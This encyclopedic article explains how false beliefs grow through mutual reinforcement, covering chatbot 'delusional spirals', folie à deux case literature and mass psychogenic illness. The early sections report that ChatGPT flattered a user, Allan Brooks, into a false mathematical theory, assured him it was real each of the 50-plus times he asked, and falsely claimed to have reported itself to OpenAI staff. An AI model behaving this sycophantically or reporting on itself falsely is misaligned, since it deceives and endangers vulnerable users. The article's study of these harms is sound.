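# Mutual reinforcement of false beliefs between people and conversational agents

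## What does it mean for two parties to reinforce each other's false belief?

Two parties reinforce each other's false belief when they respond to each other in ways that make both more confident in it. Psychiatrists have described this in close pairs since the nineteenth century, when French physicians named it *folie à deux*. It drew new attention in 2025, when newspapers reported on people who had developed extravagant false beliefs during long conversations with chatbots.

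Allan Brooks's conversation with ChatGPT, OpenAI's chatbot, is among the best documented of these. In May 2025 Brooks, a corporate recruiter near Toronto, asked it to explain pi. The New York Times later analysed the transcript in a report that also ran as DT Next's *Chatbots can go into a delusional spiral. Here’s how it happens*. Brooks remarked that current methods seemed to take a two-dimensional approach to a four-dimensional universe, and ChatGPT called this "incredibly insightful". He offered looser ideas about numbers that change over time. ChatGPT praised those too, and developed them into a theory and then into a supposed way to break the encryption that protects payments. Brooks came to accept the theory, asked what else it could do, and wrote to security agencies to warn them. Over 21 days and some 300 hours, he typed 90,000 words and received more than a million. He asked over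 50 times whether any of it was real, and each time ChatGPT assured him that it was.

### False beliefs, overvalued ideas and delusions

Most false beliefs are ordinary mistakes, and people drop them when they see the evidence. A delusion is a false belief that a person holds with strong conviction despite contrary evidence. The World Health Organization's diagnostic manual, ICD-11, adds that other members of the person's culture or subculture do not ordinarily accept the belief (quoted in CISMeF's *Delusion*). An overvalued idea falls between the two. ICD-11 describes it as an unreasonable and sustained belief of less than delusional intensity, so the person can still admit that it may be untrue (Find-A-Code, *MB26.6 Overvalued ideas*).

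Psychiatrists have never fully settled whether delusions differ from overvalued ideas only in degree. Dork, Dimenstein and colleagues (2026), in *Overvalued Ideas*, trace the term to the German psychiatrist Wernicke, who coined it in 1892 for emotionally charged beliefs that make sense given a person's character and history. Karl Jaspers later argued that a true delusion has no such understandable origin, so it is not just a stronger overvalued idea. Kristinsdottir, Freestone and colleagues (2025), in *Pathological fixation on shared beliefs*, add that delusions usually begin suddenly, while shared overvalued beliefs grow gradually. By that measure, a belief that builds up over weeks of conversation looks more like an overvalued idea than a delusion.

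The social condition is hard to apply to any belief that two parties share. Kristinsdottir and colleagues explain that psychiatrists have generally not called a belief delusional if other people also hold it, and that this rule worked fairly well until the internet let large groups form around eccentric ideas. But two people who agree are hardly a subculture, and a chatbot that agrees with someone does not count as a member of one.

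Clinicians also measure how a person holds a belief, mainly by conviction (how sure the person is), preoccupation (how much time and thought it takes up) and distress. The Peters Delusions Inventory, a questionnaire for the general population, asks about 21 unusual beliefs, and people rate each one they endorse on all three measures. The conviction scale in *Conspiracy theory and cognitive style* runs from 1, when the person does not believe the idea is true, to 5, when they believe it absolutely. *Relating latent factors of reasoning, affect, and cognition to the delusional experience* describes a scale for patients that starts instead from the patient's own summary of the belief, for instance that a neighbour is watching through hidden cameras. This scale also covers how much the belief disrupts daily life.

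There is some evidence that conviction, distress and preoccupation matter more than the number of odd beliefs. In *Dimensions of Delusions and Attribution Biases along the Continuum of Psychosis*, Tang and Leung (2015) compared 70 patients in a first episode of psychosis with 12 people who had psychotic-like experiences but were not patients, and with 642 healthy controls. The patients endorsed fewer delusion-like beliefs than the group of 12, yet scored highest on all three dimensions. The group of 12 is very small, but the result agrees with the view in *The neurobiology of schizotypy* that distress, rather than the number of beliefs, separates clinical delusions from harmless odd beliefs.

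Brooks is hard to place on these measures. He was extremely preoccupied. Milton (2026) reports in *Man vs. Machine* that he spent more than ten hours a day on ChatGPT, with little food or sleep. He was also plainly distressed, weeping and watching for surveillance vans, but his conviction wavered throughout. A Stanford psychiatrist who read hundreds of pages of the chat told the Times that she saw signs of a manic episode with psychotic features, while the therapist Brooks consulted afterwards did not consider him psychotic or clinically delusional. His resistance to evidence is difficult to judge because ChatGPT answered each piece of contrary evidence for him. When experts ignored his letters, ChatGPT told him they were silent because his findings were so serious. When his brother called him manic, it wrote a long message explaining why he was not. The term *delusional spiral* refers to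 a long exchange with a chatbot in which a user's confidence in a false belief keeps rising, whether or not the user is clinically delusional.

### One-way influence, a common source and a loop

Two parties can become sure of the same false claim without reinforcing each other's belief. If Ann tells Ben a rumour and her statements raise his confidence, but nothing he says affects hers, the influence runs one way. A person with a delusion about radio broadcasts is in a similar position, since the broadcast stays the same whatever the listener thinks of it. In Scientific American's *Truth, Romance and the Divine*, the psychiatrist Hamilton Morrin contrasts such older technologies, which could inspire delusions but not respond to the user, with chatbots, which answer. Even a chatbot can mislead a user without being influenced in return. In *Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even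 in Ideal Bayesians*, Chandra, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues (2026) model conversation mathematically and include, for comparison, a bot that makes random false claims regardless of the user's opinion.

Alternatively, Ann and Ben may have no effect on each other but trust the same newspaper. Their agreement then only repeats what the newspaper said, though it looks like confirmation. Something similar happened to Brooks. According to Milton, he sent screenshots of the chat to four old friends for an outside perspective, and their enthusiasm encouraged him. But they were responding to ChatGPT's text, so they were relying on the same source he was.

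In a *feedback loop*, Ann's statement raises Ben's confidence, Ben's reply raises Ann's, and her next statement is firmer. The same description can cover a chatbot or other AI system if "belief" means what the system's messages affirm, without implying that it has an inner life. Dohnány, Kurth-Nelson and colleagues (2026) use "belief" in much this way in *Technological folie à deux*.

A small calculation shows how the three cases differ. Credence, or degree of confidence in a claim, runs from 0 to 1, with 0.5 for a person who has no view either way. Suppose Ann starts at 0.60 on a false claim and Ben at 0.50, and each credence they hear or read shifts their own by half its distance from 0.5. In the mutual case, they take turns stating their credences. Ann states 0.60, which is 0.10 above 0.5, so Ben rises by 0.05 to 0.55. Ben then states 0.55, and Ann rises by 0.025 to 0.625. Her next statement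 therefore raises Ben's credence by more than her first did. In the one-way case, Ann repeats 0.60 whatever Ben replies. In the common-source case, Ann and Ben never speak to each other, and both read 0.60 in the same newspaper every round.

| After round | Loop: Ann | Loop: Ben | One-way: Ann | One-way: Ben | Common source: Ann | Common source: Ben |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.60 | 0.50 | 0.60 | 0.50 | 0.60 | 0.50 |
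| 1 | 0.63 | 0.55 | 0.60 | 0.55 | 0.65 | 0.55 |
| 2 | 0.68 | 0.61 | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.70 | 0.60 |
| 3 | 0.78 | 0.70 | 0.60 | 0.65 | 0.75 | 0.65 |
| 4 | 0.96 | 0.84 | 0.60 | 0.70 | 0.80 | 0.70 |
| 5 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.60 | 0.75 | 0.85 | 0.75 |

Both parties reach certainty in the fifth round (the calculation stops at 1), although neither has learned anything about the world. Ann becomes certain because her initial hunch keeps coming back to her through Ben, and she counts it each time as new evidence. The loop can strengthen true beliefs as well as false ones. If Ann starts at 0.40, the figures mirror those in the table and both parties end up certain that the claim is false.

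People usually have other sources of evidence. Suppose this evidence moves each party's confidence a fraction *d* of the way back to 0.5 every round, and write *a* for the weight Ann gives to Ben's statements and *b* for the weight Ben gives to hers. Confidence then runs away only if *a* × *b* is greater than *d*². If both weights are one half, outside evidence has to undo more than half of each party's departure from 0.5 every round to bring the pair back. If either weight is zero, there is no runaway. Isolation makes runaway easier by reducing *d*. Real people do not shift by fixed fractions, but the condition shows why it matters whether influence runs in both directions.

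Final agreement is therefore also poor evidence of a loop, since all three routes can lead to it. An investigator needs to know who changed after whom, or to hold one party fixed and watch the other. Dohnány and colleagues hypothesize that user and chatbot each make the other more likely to affirm a false belief, which they call *bidirectional belief amplification*. They tested this in simulation. One copy of the language model GPT-4o-mini played a user with some degree of paranoia, another played a chatbot with one of six conversational styles, and the two discussed a worrying event at work for ten turns. Across 300 such conversations, paranoia on each side increased paranoia on the other. The simulation tested only how language models respond to each other's text, and the researchers acknowledge that human users might respond differently.

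### Why a chatbot's replies follow the user

A chatbot runs on a large language model, a neural network first trained to predict the next word in a very large body of text. The model writes a reply one word (or piece of a word) at a time, each a likely continuation of all the text before it. That earlier text, called the *context*, includes both the user's messages and the chatbot's own previous replies. An ordinary conversation does not retrain the model, so the user influences the next reply through the context.

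When a user types an opinion, that opinion and any reply endorsing it become part of the input for every later reply. After a hundred messages about a revolutionary theory, the chatbot is likely to produce another in the same spirit. Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member who reviewed the Brooks transcript for the Times, compares chatbots to improvising actors, who build on what the scene has established.

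The Times reporters tested how much of this behavior was specific to ChatGPT. They gave excerpts of fewer than 20 messages from the conversation to two rival models, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, and asked each for the next reply. Both responded much as ChatGPT had, regardless of where in the conversation the excerpt came from. Yet when Brooks himself described the discoveries to Gemini in a new chat, it replied that the chance they were real was close to zero, and he soon gave up the belief. DT Next attributes the difference to the fresh start, which probably explains most of it. But Milton records that about a week earlier, Brooks had asked Gemini leading questions, and it had described a mind almost without precedent. The second time, he presented the discoveries neutrally, as a hypothetical. A user can evidently carry the bias into a new conversation through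 the wording of the first message.

Memory across conversations makes it harder to start fresh. In early 2025 OpenAI gave ChatGPT a feature, on by default, that draws details from a user's past chats into new ones. The Times observed that reports of delusional chats seemed to increase at about the same time. The timing suggests a link but doesn't establish one, because press attention was growing too.

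Context explains how a user's view gets into the replies, but the replies' tendency to endorse it has more to do with a later stage of training. Developers have people score sample responses, then adjust the model to make responses like the high-scoring ones more likely. Dohnány and colleagues argue that the scores reflect the raters' biases. People prefer information that supports what they already think, and validation feels good, so raters may give an answer a high score because it is accurate or merely because it is agreeable. The result, which nobody has to intend, is *sycophancy*, a chatbot's tendency to agree with and validate what the user says, whether or not it is true. Chandra and colleagues point out that users also spend more time with agreeable bots, which gives companies little commercial reason to remove the trait. Still, shortly before Brooks asked about pi, OpenAI withdrew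 an update to ChatGPT after users complained of excessive flattery.

Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, later ran the company's safety tools on one of Brooks's conversations, which had more than 200 messages. Milton reports that the tools classed 86 per cent of ChatGPT's messages as unwavering agreement and 91 per cent as flattery about how unique Brooks was.

Sycophancy does not obviously account for the 50 failed reality checks, though. A program that only echoed Brooks should have echoed his doubts too, and Dohnány and colleagues note that chatbots tend to back down too readily when users challenge them. ChatGPT may not have backed down because a question such as whether he sounded crazy has a pleasant answer, and because by then the context held a long story in which he was a genius. Its messages did eventually concede, after Brooks had spent half an hour pasting Gemini's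 objections into the chat, and one described what had happened as a "feedback loop". These messages are weak evidence of what happened, because others from the same exchange claimed that ChatGPT had reported itself to staff at OpenAI, which it had no means of doing.

### Four settings

Mutual reinforcement may occur wherever each party's statements reach the other. The simplest setting is two people in close contact. Its clinical form is induced delusional disorder, in which one person takes on a delusion from someone close to them. In a larger group, where each member sees and hears many others, a shared belief can accompany bodily symptoms, as in mass psychogenic illness, the rapid spread of real symptoms for which investigators find no physical cause. Mutual reinforcement may also occur between a user and a chatbot, whose replies depend on its training and context, or among AI agents with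 no person in the exchange. An AI agent is a language model that acts over many steps with tools, memory or messages from other agents. In a group of agents, the output of one enters the context of the next.

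## How does a delusion pass between two people who are close?

In induced delusional disorder, the *inducer* has the delusion first, and the *induced person*, usually a relative or spouse, adopts it. Almost all the evidence comes from doctors' published accounts of single pairs and from reviews that count the features these accounts share.

### Lasègue and Falret's conditions

Physicians described such pairs well before they had a name for them. *Crime and Folie À Deux* (online 2018) mentions a case that William Harvey noted in 1651 and a fuller description by Kenelm Digby in 1658. The French psychiatrists Charles Lasègue and Jules Falret coined the term *folie à deux* in 1877 and tried to identify the circumstances in which it happens.

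*Folie a Deux*, a case report from a medical ward, summarises three conditions that Lasègue and Falret set for a delusion to pass between two people. One person is more active and intelligent, and imposes the delusion on a more passive partner. The two live closely together without outside influence. The delusion is also fairly plausible, because it draws on common experiences, hopes and anxieties. A belief that relatives have cheated the household out of an inheritance would meet this condition more easily than a belief that the first person's organs have turned to glass. Lasègue and Falret thought the second person also needed something to gain. They wrote that people yield to madness only when it lets them glimpse a cherished dream coming true, in a passage quoted in Portuguese in *A loucura como fenômeno transindividual* (Costa Pereira, 2006).

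They thought only the inducer was truly ill and the partner was merely "absurdly credulous". If so, the partner's belief should fade once the inducer is gone, because nothing else supports it. Much of the later argument is about whether this happens.

### Four subtypes

Other psychiatrists soon found pairs that did not fit. By 1885 they had described four types. The American psychiatrist Alexander Gralnick brought these together in a 1942 review of 103 cases. The table's definitions are based on those in StatPearls, an online medical reference.

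| Subtype | Second person beforehand | How the delusion appears | After separation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imposed (Lasègue and Falret, 1877) | Not psychotic | The second person takes over the inducer's delusion | The second person soon gives it up |
| Simultaneous (Régis, 1880) | Predisposed, as is the partner | Both become psychotic at about the same time | The definition does not specify |
| Communicated (Marandon de Montyel, 1881) | Not psychotic | The second person accepts the delusion after long resistance | The second person keeps it |
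| Induced (Lehmann, 1885) | Already psychotic | The second person adopts new delusions from the partner | The definition does not specify |

Régis's simultaneous type covers two people who live together, undergo the same harmful influences and become deluded together, without either influencing the other, as Pronier (1892) explains in *Étude sur la contagion de la folie*, a Geneva medical thesis. This is the common-source case, like Ann and Ben reading the same newspaper. Doctors may find it hard to recognise because they often see the pair only after both are ill, and the family has to remember who changed first. Pronier also records an objection from a contemporary, Knittel, that many pairs fall between the types.

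Imposed and communicated psychosis differ mainly in what happens after separation, so nobody can confidently distinguish them until the partners have spent time apart. The textbook statement that imposed delusions disappear after separation is therefore true by definition and doesn't show how many induced people recover this way.

### How psychiatrists diagnose it now

In 1956 Dewhurst and Todd proposed three criteria that avoid this problem because they don't mention separation. As Christopherson and Robertson report them, there must be positive evidence that the partners have been intimately associated, their delusions must be very similar in content, and they must unequivocally accept, support and share each other's ideas. Christopherson and Robertson applied the criteria to a mother and son, who met all three. But a pair with simultaneous psychosis would also meet them, because none of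 the criteria concerns who had the delusion first.

According to eMedicine's *Shared Psychotic Disorder*, the tenth edition of the World Health Organization's manual, ICD-10, required that two people share a delusion and support each other in it, that they have an unusually close relationship, and that the timing or context show that one induced it in the other. ICD-10 gave this condition, induced delusional disorder, its own code, but ICD-11 does not. CISMeF lists it under delusional disorder in general, and the January 2026 text in Find-A-Code's *6A24 Delusional disorder* (2026) divides that category only by whether the symptoms are current or in remission. According to the same text, delusional disorder typically lasts at least three months, which fits the person who induced the delusion better than an induced person who recovers within days of leaving home.

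The American manual, the DSM, has moved the same way. Its third edition listed shared paranoid disorder and its fourth, DSM-IV, shared psychotic disorder. Costa Pereira notes that DSM-IV ruled out the diagnosis if the second person had been psychotic before, which excluded Lehmann's type. DSM-5 dropped the separate disorder and instead lists "delusional symptoms in partner of individual with delusional disorder" as an example in a residual category. eMedicine explains that the partner may not fully meet the criteria for delusional disorder. As a result of the change, it is hard to tell how common the condition is from hospital statistics based on current codes.

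### What the reviews counted

Gralnick's review settled the terminology but did little to test it. Newman and Harbit (2010), in *Folie à Deux and the Courts*, found little evidence that anyone validated the diagnosis over the following decades. In the next large review, *Shared Psychotic Disorder*, Silveira and Seeman (1995) analysed case reports from 1942 to 1993 that met the DSM-IV criteria. Arnone, Patel and Tan (2006), in *The nosological significance of Folie à Deux*, extended the search to 2005. They found 64 cases, kept the 42 that gave enough detail and involved only one induced person, and compared their figures with those for Silveira and Seeman's 61 pairs.

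| | 1942–1993 (61 pairs) | 1993–2005 (42 pairs) |
|---|---|---|
| Married or common-law couples | 18 (30%) | 22 (52%) |
| Parent and child | 19 (31%) | 8 (19%) |
| Siblings | 18 (30%) | 11 (26%) |
| Friends | 6 (10%) | 1 (2%) |
| Socially isolated pairs | 67% | 27 (64%) |
| Induced person had another psychiatric diagnosis | 48 (89% of those with data) | 12 (29%) |

Silveira and Seeman's best-known figure is that 90.2 per cent of pairs (55 of 61) were couples (18), siblings (19), or parent and child (18). This is less informative than it looks, because DSM-IV required a close relationship for the diagnosis, so the review could hardly have found many pairs of strangers.

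The figure for isolation is less certain. Silveira and Seeman's abstract gives 67.3 per cent, but Arnone and colleagues report that the same review found 53 isolated pairs, or 84 per cent. Their numbers are inconsistent, since 53 out of their total of 61 would be 87 per cent, so the original figure is the better one to use. It is also close to the 64 per cent that Arnone and colleagues found in their own cases.

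The most puzzling result is in the last row of the table, where the share of induced people with another diagnosis fell from 89 to 29 per cent between two reviews with similar rules for including cases. The original doctors probably differed in what they looked for and wrote down, or the two review teams differed in what they counted, since induced people are unlikely to have become so much healthier. Either way, the figures are weak evidence of how often induced people have another diagnosis.

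Lasègue and Falret's account of a strong partner and a weak one has only limited support. Arnone and colleagues found records of a passive personality in five induced people and of cognitive impairment in three. These low numbers may partly reflect a lack of detail in the case reports, but they give no reason to think that passivity is necessary. Nineteenth-century doctors also thought women especially susceptible. Pronier counted 75 women among 113 induced adults and attributed this to female character. The two modern reviews found similar proportions, 38 of 61 in the older and 28 of 42 in the newer, although both teams judged the difference not statistically significant. Pronier's explanation now looks outdated, and a simpler possibility is that more women than men spent their days at home with the ill person.

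*Shared psychotic disorder in children and young people* (Vigo, Ilzarbe and colleagues, 2019) reviews cases involving people under 18. Of 408 articles published since 1980, 27 were usable, and they covered 48 young people from 30 families. Forty-two had adopted another person's delusion, and six had induced one in somebody else. About three quarters of those who adopted a delusion were socially isolated, and most were first-degree relatives of the person they adopted it from.

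### From contact to conviction

A delusion is usually thought to pass between two close people because one of them hears it often from someone they trust. Lasègue and Falret assumed that this meant living together, but a recent Spanish case suggests otherwise. *Shared psychosis at a distance* (Castelao-Almodovar, Arce de la Riva and colleagues, 2025) describes a 59-year-old woman whose sister had become convinced, during a difficult divorce, that people were persecuting her. The two spoke often by telephone, and over five years the woman came to believe in the same persecution and surveillance. In July 2024 her sister visited her in Madrid, and the woman's symptoms worsened so much that she went into hospital. Conversation alone was apparently enough to pass the delusion on, which bears on any comparison with chatbots, though living under one roof seems to have strengthened it.

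Isolation removes the people who might disagree. StatPearls describes a frightened and confused person who has nobody else to compare impressions with, and whose own feelings match what the inducer says. The delusion may also cause isolation. A household that believes the neighbours are spying on it will stop inviting them in. One patient in *Folie À Trois* (2023) was too paranoid to use a mobile phone and had no support except her sister, who shared her delusion. Case reports usually begin after both people are ill, so they rarely show whether the isolation or the delusion came first.

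Dependence then makes disagreement risky. A child or a frail parent who contradicts the inducer may lose the only person who looks after them, and StatPearls suggests that accepting the belief can come to seem the only way to keep the relationship. The 19 parent–child pairs from 1942 to 1993 give this some support, since the child was the induced person in 14 of them (about 74 per cent). But in the other five, a parent took the delusion over from a child, and clinicians have also described couples whose roles reversed.

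The content of the delusion matters too. StatPearls describes a woman who had been deluded for several years and accused her husband of having a mistress. He had erectile dysfunction, and she claimed that the mistress was stimulating him with sildenafil and narcotics. He eventually accepted this. The idea was false, and he should have known whether he had a mistress, but it offered an explanation for a real and distressing problem. This is close to what Lasègue and Falret meant by a plausible delusion in which the second person has a personal stake.

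Relatives usually take time to accept a delusion. In the cases Pronier read, some held out for only two or three days, others for weeks and a few for months. He thought that living with a deluded person wore them down through fear, grief, sleepless nights and repeated, fruitless arguments, until they were too exhausted to object. He also believed that people with a stronger predisposition gave in sooner, but he had no independent measure of predisposition to test this.

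In the last step, both partners elaborate the delusion, and this is the only step in which the influence clearly runs both ways. Lasègue and Falret described one-way influence, from an active partner to a receptive one. Eugen Bleuler, the Swiss psychiatrist, later gave the induced person a larger role. According to Costa Pereira, Bleuler held that sharing the delusion reassures both partners that it is justified and encourages them to develop it more systematically. This creates a feedback loop in which the induced person supplies new details, such as a car that has passed the house twice, and the inducer takes them as independent confirmation.

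There is surprisingly little evidence that a partner's agreement strengthens the inducer's delusion. Dewhurst and Todd's criteria and ICD-10 both require partners to support each other's belief, so diagnosed pairs will show mutual support whether or not it strengthened the delusion. A better test would be whether inducers become less certain once their partners stop agreeing with them, but the two large reviews don't report this. *Delusions of a Magic Man Shared by Codependent Twin Sisters* (2022) describes an inducer who remained psychotic during separations while her twin improved. Her delusion evidently did not need her sister's agreement to persist. That agreement may still have made the delusion more detailed or more firmly held, but the case can't show whether it did.

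Bleuler also thought that induction rarely made a healthy person fully psychotic, and that long contact more often left the partner with mild suspicion or overvalued ideas. In 98 per cent of the cases Arnone and colleagues studied, however, the induced person's delusions were as intense as the inducer's, although hallucinations were often weaker. Both could be true, because someone who has become only a little suspicious of the neighbours is unlikely to see a psychiatrist, and even less likely to be described in a journal.

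### Does separation end the induced person's belief?

Separation sometimes relieves the induced person's symptoms, and the twins are among the better examples. They had lived together since birth. Earlier hospital notes showed that the induced twin's symptoms had resolved shortly after each separation from her sister, even though she had carried a diagnosis of schizophrenia for ten years. This repeated pattern is harder to dismiss as coincidence than a single recovery would be. But the effect of separation is hard to isolate, because a hospital stay also brings staff who don't share the belief, rest and often medication.

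In most of the recent cases, medication makes it hard to tell what led to recovery. The Spanish woman recovered, and came to see her sister's influence on her beliefs, after she started an antipsychotic and an antidepressant and had less contact with her sister, so nobody can say which of these changes helped. *Shared psychotic disorder* (Ivanovic Kovacevic, Sobot and colleagues, 2022) offers a rough comparison within one Serbian family. It describes the treatment of two brothers, aged 16 and 17, who had taken on their mother's belief that people had been recording and monitoring them since their father died. Both boys took low doses of medication for anxiety, and after a few days the older one also started the antipsychotic aripiprazole. Both recovered, the younger one without an antipsychotic. But his symptoms had been less severe, and his brother might have recovered without one too.

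Medication does not always work either. *Folie a deux / induced delusional disorder* (Lourenço, Falcão and colleagues, 2023) describes a 56-year-old woman who had believed for five years, since her mother's death, that neighbours were persecuting her and her sister. An antipsychotic reduced her symptoms but did not eliminate them.

The only comparison of any size comes from the review of children. Doctors initially separated 18 of 45 children from the adults involved, and Vigo and colleagues found no difference in outcome between these children and the rest. This counts against the view in StatPearls that children should, in theory, benefit from separation more than adults do. Separation may still help, however. Doctors may have separated the children who were in the worst state, which would hide a real benefit. The sample was also small. Even if 15 of the 18 separated children had recovered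 and only 16 of the other 27, a standard statistical test would not have found a significant difference.

Arnone and colleagues go further and conclude that separation is insufficient in many cases, but their figures don't establish this. They list eight people with induced delusions who had separation alone, 13 who had separation with medication, and 26 who had medication alone. That makes 47 in a sample of 42, so some people must appear more than once. More importantly, the figures show only which treatments doctors chose, and the review gives no recovery rates for any of them. When a psychiatrist prescribes an antipsychotic on the day of admission, there is no way to learn whether separation alone would have been enough. Better evidence for their conclusion comes from individual patients whose delusions outlasted separation, including one whom two of the three reviewers had described in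 2004.

Patients whose delusion persists after separation can also drop out of the count. StatPearls advises doctors to reconsider the diagnosis in these cases, which is sensible in the clinic because the person may have an illness of their own that needs treatment. But if doctors then change the diagnosis to schizophrenia or delusional disorder, the patients still counted as having an induced delusion will mostly be those who recovered, and separation will look more effective than it is.

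In a systematic review, *'Come share my world' of 'madness'*, Menculini and colleagues (2020) screened 834 records and judged only nine papers eligible. They found conflicting treatment outcomes. Separation probably helps some people who adopted the other's delusion quickly and others hardly at all, but we have no sound estimate of how many belong to each group. According to StatPearls, separation may also aggravate the condition.

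### Shared vulnerability

Close relatives share genes and often a difficult home, so both might be liable to psychosis, with one falling ill a little earlier. Arnone and colleagues favour a version of this explanation, suggesting that contact with the inducer may only trigger an illness that the induced person would have developed anyway. They point out that inducers and induced people had similar psychiatric backgrounds. A family history of mental illness was recorded for ten inducers and 12 induced people, and a previous psychiatric illness for ten inducers and five induced people. Neither difference was statistically significant.

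These comparisons are weaker than they appear. Nineteen of the 42 pairs were blood relatives, who have much the same family history by definition. Most of the original reports also left out family history, so illness in those families can't be ruled out. Pronier had the same problem in 1892. The family information in his 104 cases was so incomplete that he refused to compile statistics on heredity, and he gave only his impression that it mattered slightly more in these cases than in other acquired mental illness. Twice as many inducers as induced people had a previous illness. With groups this small, the lack of statistical significance doesn't show that inducers and induced people are alike.

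Couples are hard to explain by genes alone. They made up 30 per cent of the earlier pairs and 52 per cent of the later ones, and they do not normally share recent ancestors. The third person in *Folie À Trois* was not a relative either, but took on the delusion of a fellow patient on her psychiatric ward. Genes could still play a part, because she was already ill enough to be in hospital, and people with psychiatric troubles may tend to marry one another. But these cases rule out the idea that two people must inherit the *same* risk to share a delusion.

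A shared liability to psychosis also does not explain why the delusions match. It might make two sisters paranoid, but the one in Madrid had to learn from the other about the divorce and the surveillance supposedly connected with it. It seems most reasonable that vulnerability affects which people adopt a delusion, and that they learn its content from the person who already has it. Silveira and Seeman similarly conclude that the condition probably arises in predisposed people who share a psychotic person's isolation.

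That still leaves open whether induced people would have become psychotic without the inducer. If contact only brought forward an illness that was coming anyway, many of them should eventually develop psychosis of their own. Vigo and colleagues found that children who had been inducers were more likely than induced children to meet the criteria for a major psychotic illness later. This fits the older idea that the two roles are different, but the finding rests on just six inducers.

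Many recent reports can't separate the explanations. *Shared psychotic disorder* (2023) describes a Swiss case in which a 21-year-old man and his mother held the same delusions. He was close to her, had a first-degree relative with psychosis and had a history of neglect. The report reasonably suggests that all three contributed.

### Published cases and the missing denominator

Case reports describe people who adopted another person's delusion, but leave out those who lived with a deluded relative for years without coming to share the belief. Without this larger group, the *denominator*, researchers cannot tell how likely transmission is or which circumstances make it more likely.

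Authors mention isolation more than any other risk factor. About two thirds of published pairs were isolated. If two thirds of all households with a deluded member are isolated, then isolation makes no difference to the risk. If only one third are, transmission is four times as common in isolated households as in the others. The case reports are compatible with both possibilities because they contain no figure for households where the delusion did not spread.

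The published cases are also an unusual sample. StatPearls cites estimates that shared psychosis accounts for 1.7 to 2.6 per cent of psychiatric admissions. At that rate, a hospital with 1,000 admissions a year would see around 20 cases, yet Arnone and colleagues found only 64 in twelve years of medical literature worldwide. Either the estimates are much too high or nearly all cases go unpublished. According to StatPearls, doctors often miss the condition, since they may treat the inducer without discovering that someone at home has the same delusion.

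Doctors tend to write up unusual cases, and journals tend to prefer them. Twins may be an example. They made up five of the 11 sibling pairs in the later review, a much higher proportion than among siblings in general. This could mean that shared genes matter a great deal, that twins are exceptionally close, or that cases involving twins are more likely to be published. Cases with severe consequences also attract attention. *Folie à deux* (Andrea, Zsuzsanna and Ibolya Anna, 2026) describes a Hungarian woman of 68 and her son of 38, who lived in rural isolation and shared delusions about their bodies. Both had stopped eating solid food and lost weight by the time they reached hospital. Andrea and colleagues say there is too little information on how often people who live with an inducer develop delusional ideas, or on how they fare afterwards.

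## How does illness without a physical cause spread through a group?

Published cases of shared delusion leave out the relatives who did not share the delusion. This omission is easier to avoid in studies of unexplained illness in schools and factories, because investigators can question everyone in the building, including the people who stayed well.

Older texts call mass psychogenic illness "mass hysteria". Jones (2000), in *Mass Psychogenic Illness*, notes that half of the outbreaks reported between 1973 and 1993 happened in schools and 29 per cent in factories. Epidemiologists call the first person to fall ill the *index case*.

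### The McMinnville outbreak

On 12 November 1998, a teacher at the high school in McMinnville, Tennessee, noticed a smell like petrol about 15 minutes after she arrived. She soon had a headache, nausea, dizziness and shortness of breath, and several students in her room developed similar symptoms. More students reported symptoms while the class was leaving, and the school sounded its fire alarm. A large crowd of students and staff then watched firefighters, police and medical crews from three counties arrive and ambulances take away the teacher and several students.

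That day 100 people went to the local emergency room: 80 students, 19 staff and a relative who had come to collect a child. The hospital admitted 38 of them overnight and discharged them all the next morning. The fire department, the gas company and state safety inspectors found nothing wrong with the building, so it reopened on Monday. On Tuesday morning several students became ill enough to need ambulances. The school evacuated again, and another 71 people went to the emergency room.

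*Mass Psychogenic Illness Attributed to Toxic Exposure at a High School* (Jones, Craig and colleagues, 2000) describes the search for a cause involving 12 government agencies. Investigators surveyed the area from the air, explored nearby caves, drilled into the ground around the school and took more than 220 air samples. They also collected blood from 98 people and urine from 100, and tested the samples for pesticides, mercury, solvents and other volatile compounds. Nothing they found could explain the illness.

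The pattern of illness did not fit a gas either. On the first day, people fell ill in 36 classrooms served by several independent ventilation systems. Six others became ill outdoors, four at home and two while visiting students in hospital. Of the 186 people in the initial group, 120 reported an unusual smell, but they used more than 30 words to describe it and reported it in more than 31 places. Forty-one said they had a fever, although medical records showed only one with a temperature above 37.7°C.

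### Seeing someone ill

A month later, the investigators gave a questionnaire to 284 students in the index teacher's classroom and 15 other classrooms chosen at random. Seventy-one of the students had been ill. The table shows the share who fell ill with and without each of four factors. Relative risk is the first share divided by the second.

| Factor | Ill, with the factor | Ill, without it | Relative risk |
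|---|---|---|---|
| Reported an unusual smell | 44 of 90 (49%) | 27 of 194 (14%) | 3.5 |
| Knew that a classmate was ill | 47 of 103 (46%) | 24 of 181 (13%) | 3.4 |
| Female | 55 of 166 (33%) | 16 of 118 (14%) | 2.4 |
| Saw another ill person | 42 of 106 (40%) | 29 of 178 (16%) | 2.4 |

Epidemiologists call this *line-of-sight* spread, in which people develop symptoms after seeing others who have them. The name is slightly too narrow, since 29 of the 71 ill students had not seen anyone ill. Some of them may have become ill just from hearing about a sick classmate. Most of the students who saw someone ill stayed well.

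Illness did not depend on where students were before the alarm, as it should have if a gas had caused it. Otherwise, a gas could have produced a similar association, because students who see each other fall ill are often breathing the same air. A more serious problem is that some students may have fallen ill before they saw anyone else ill. Someone who felt sick and went to the emergency room would have seen many other sick people there. Students were also recalling events after a month of rumours and news reports, and those who had been ill had more reason to remember a smell. The analysis took each factor separately, so it can't show how much seeing an ill person added to knowing one.

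Experiments can establish that a suggestion came before the symptoms. In *Illness by suggestion*, Lorber, Mazzoni and Kirsch (2007) randomly assigned students to inhale or not inhale an inert substance, which they described as a suspected environmental toxin linked to four symptoms. Half the students also watched a woman, secretly working with the researchers, inhale it and then display those symptoms. Students who inhaled the substance reported a greater increase in symptoms than those who did not, especially in the four named symptoms. Watching the woman increased those four symptoms further among women, but not significantly among men.

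This seemed to explain why outbreaks affect more women than men, but the person acting ill was a woman, so only the female students were watching someone of their own sex. In *The effects of observation and gender on psychogenic symptoms*, Mazzoni, Foan and colleagues (2010) tested healthy volunteers, who rated their symptoms every ten minutes for an hour. Watching someone display the symptoms had an effect that did not depend on the volunteer's sex. The presence of a person of the same sex also increased the expected symptoms, even when that person seemed well. The women in the earlier experiment may therefore have responded more strongly partly because another woman was present.

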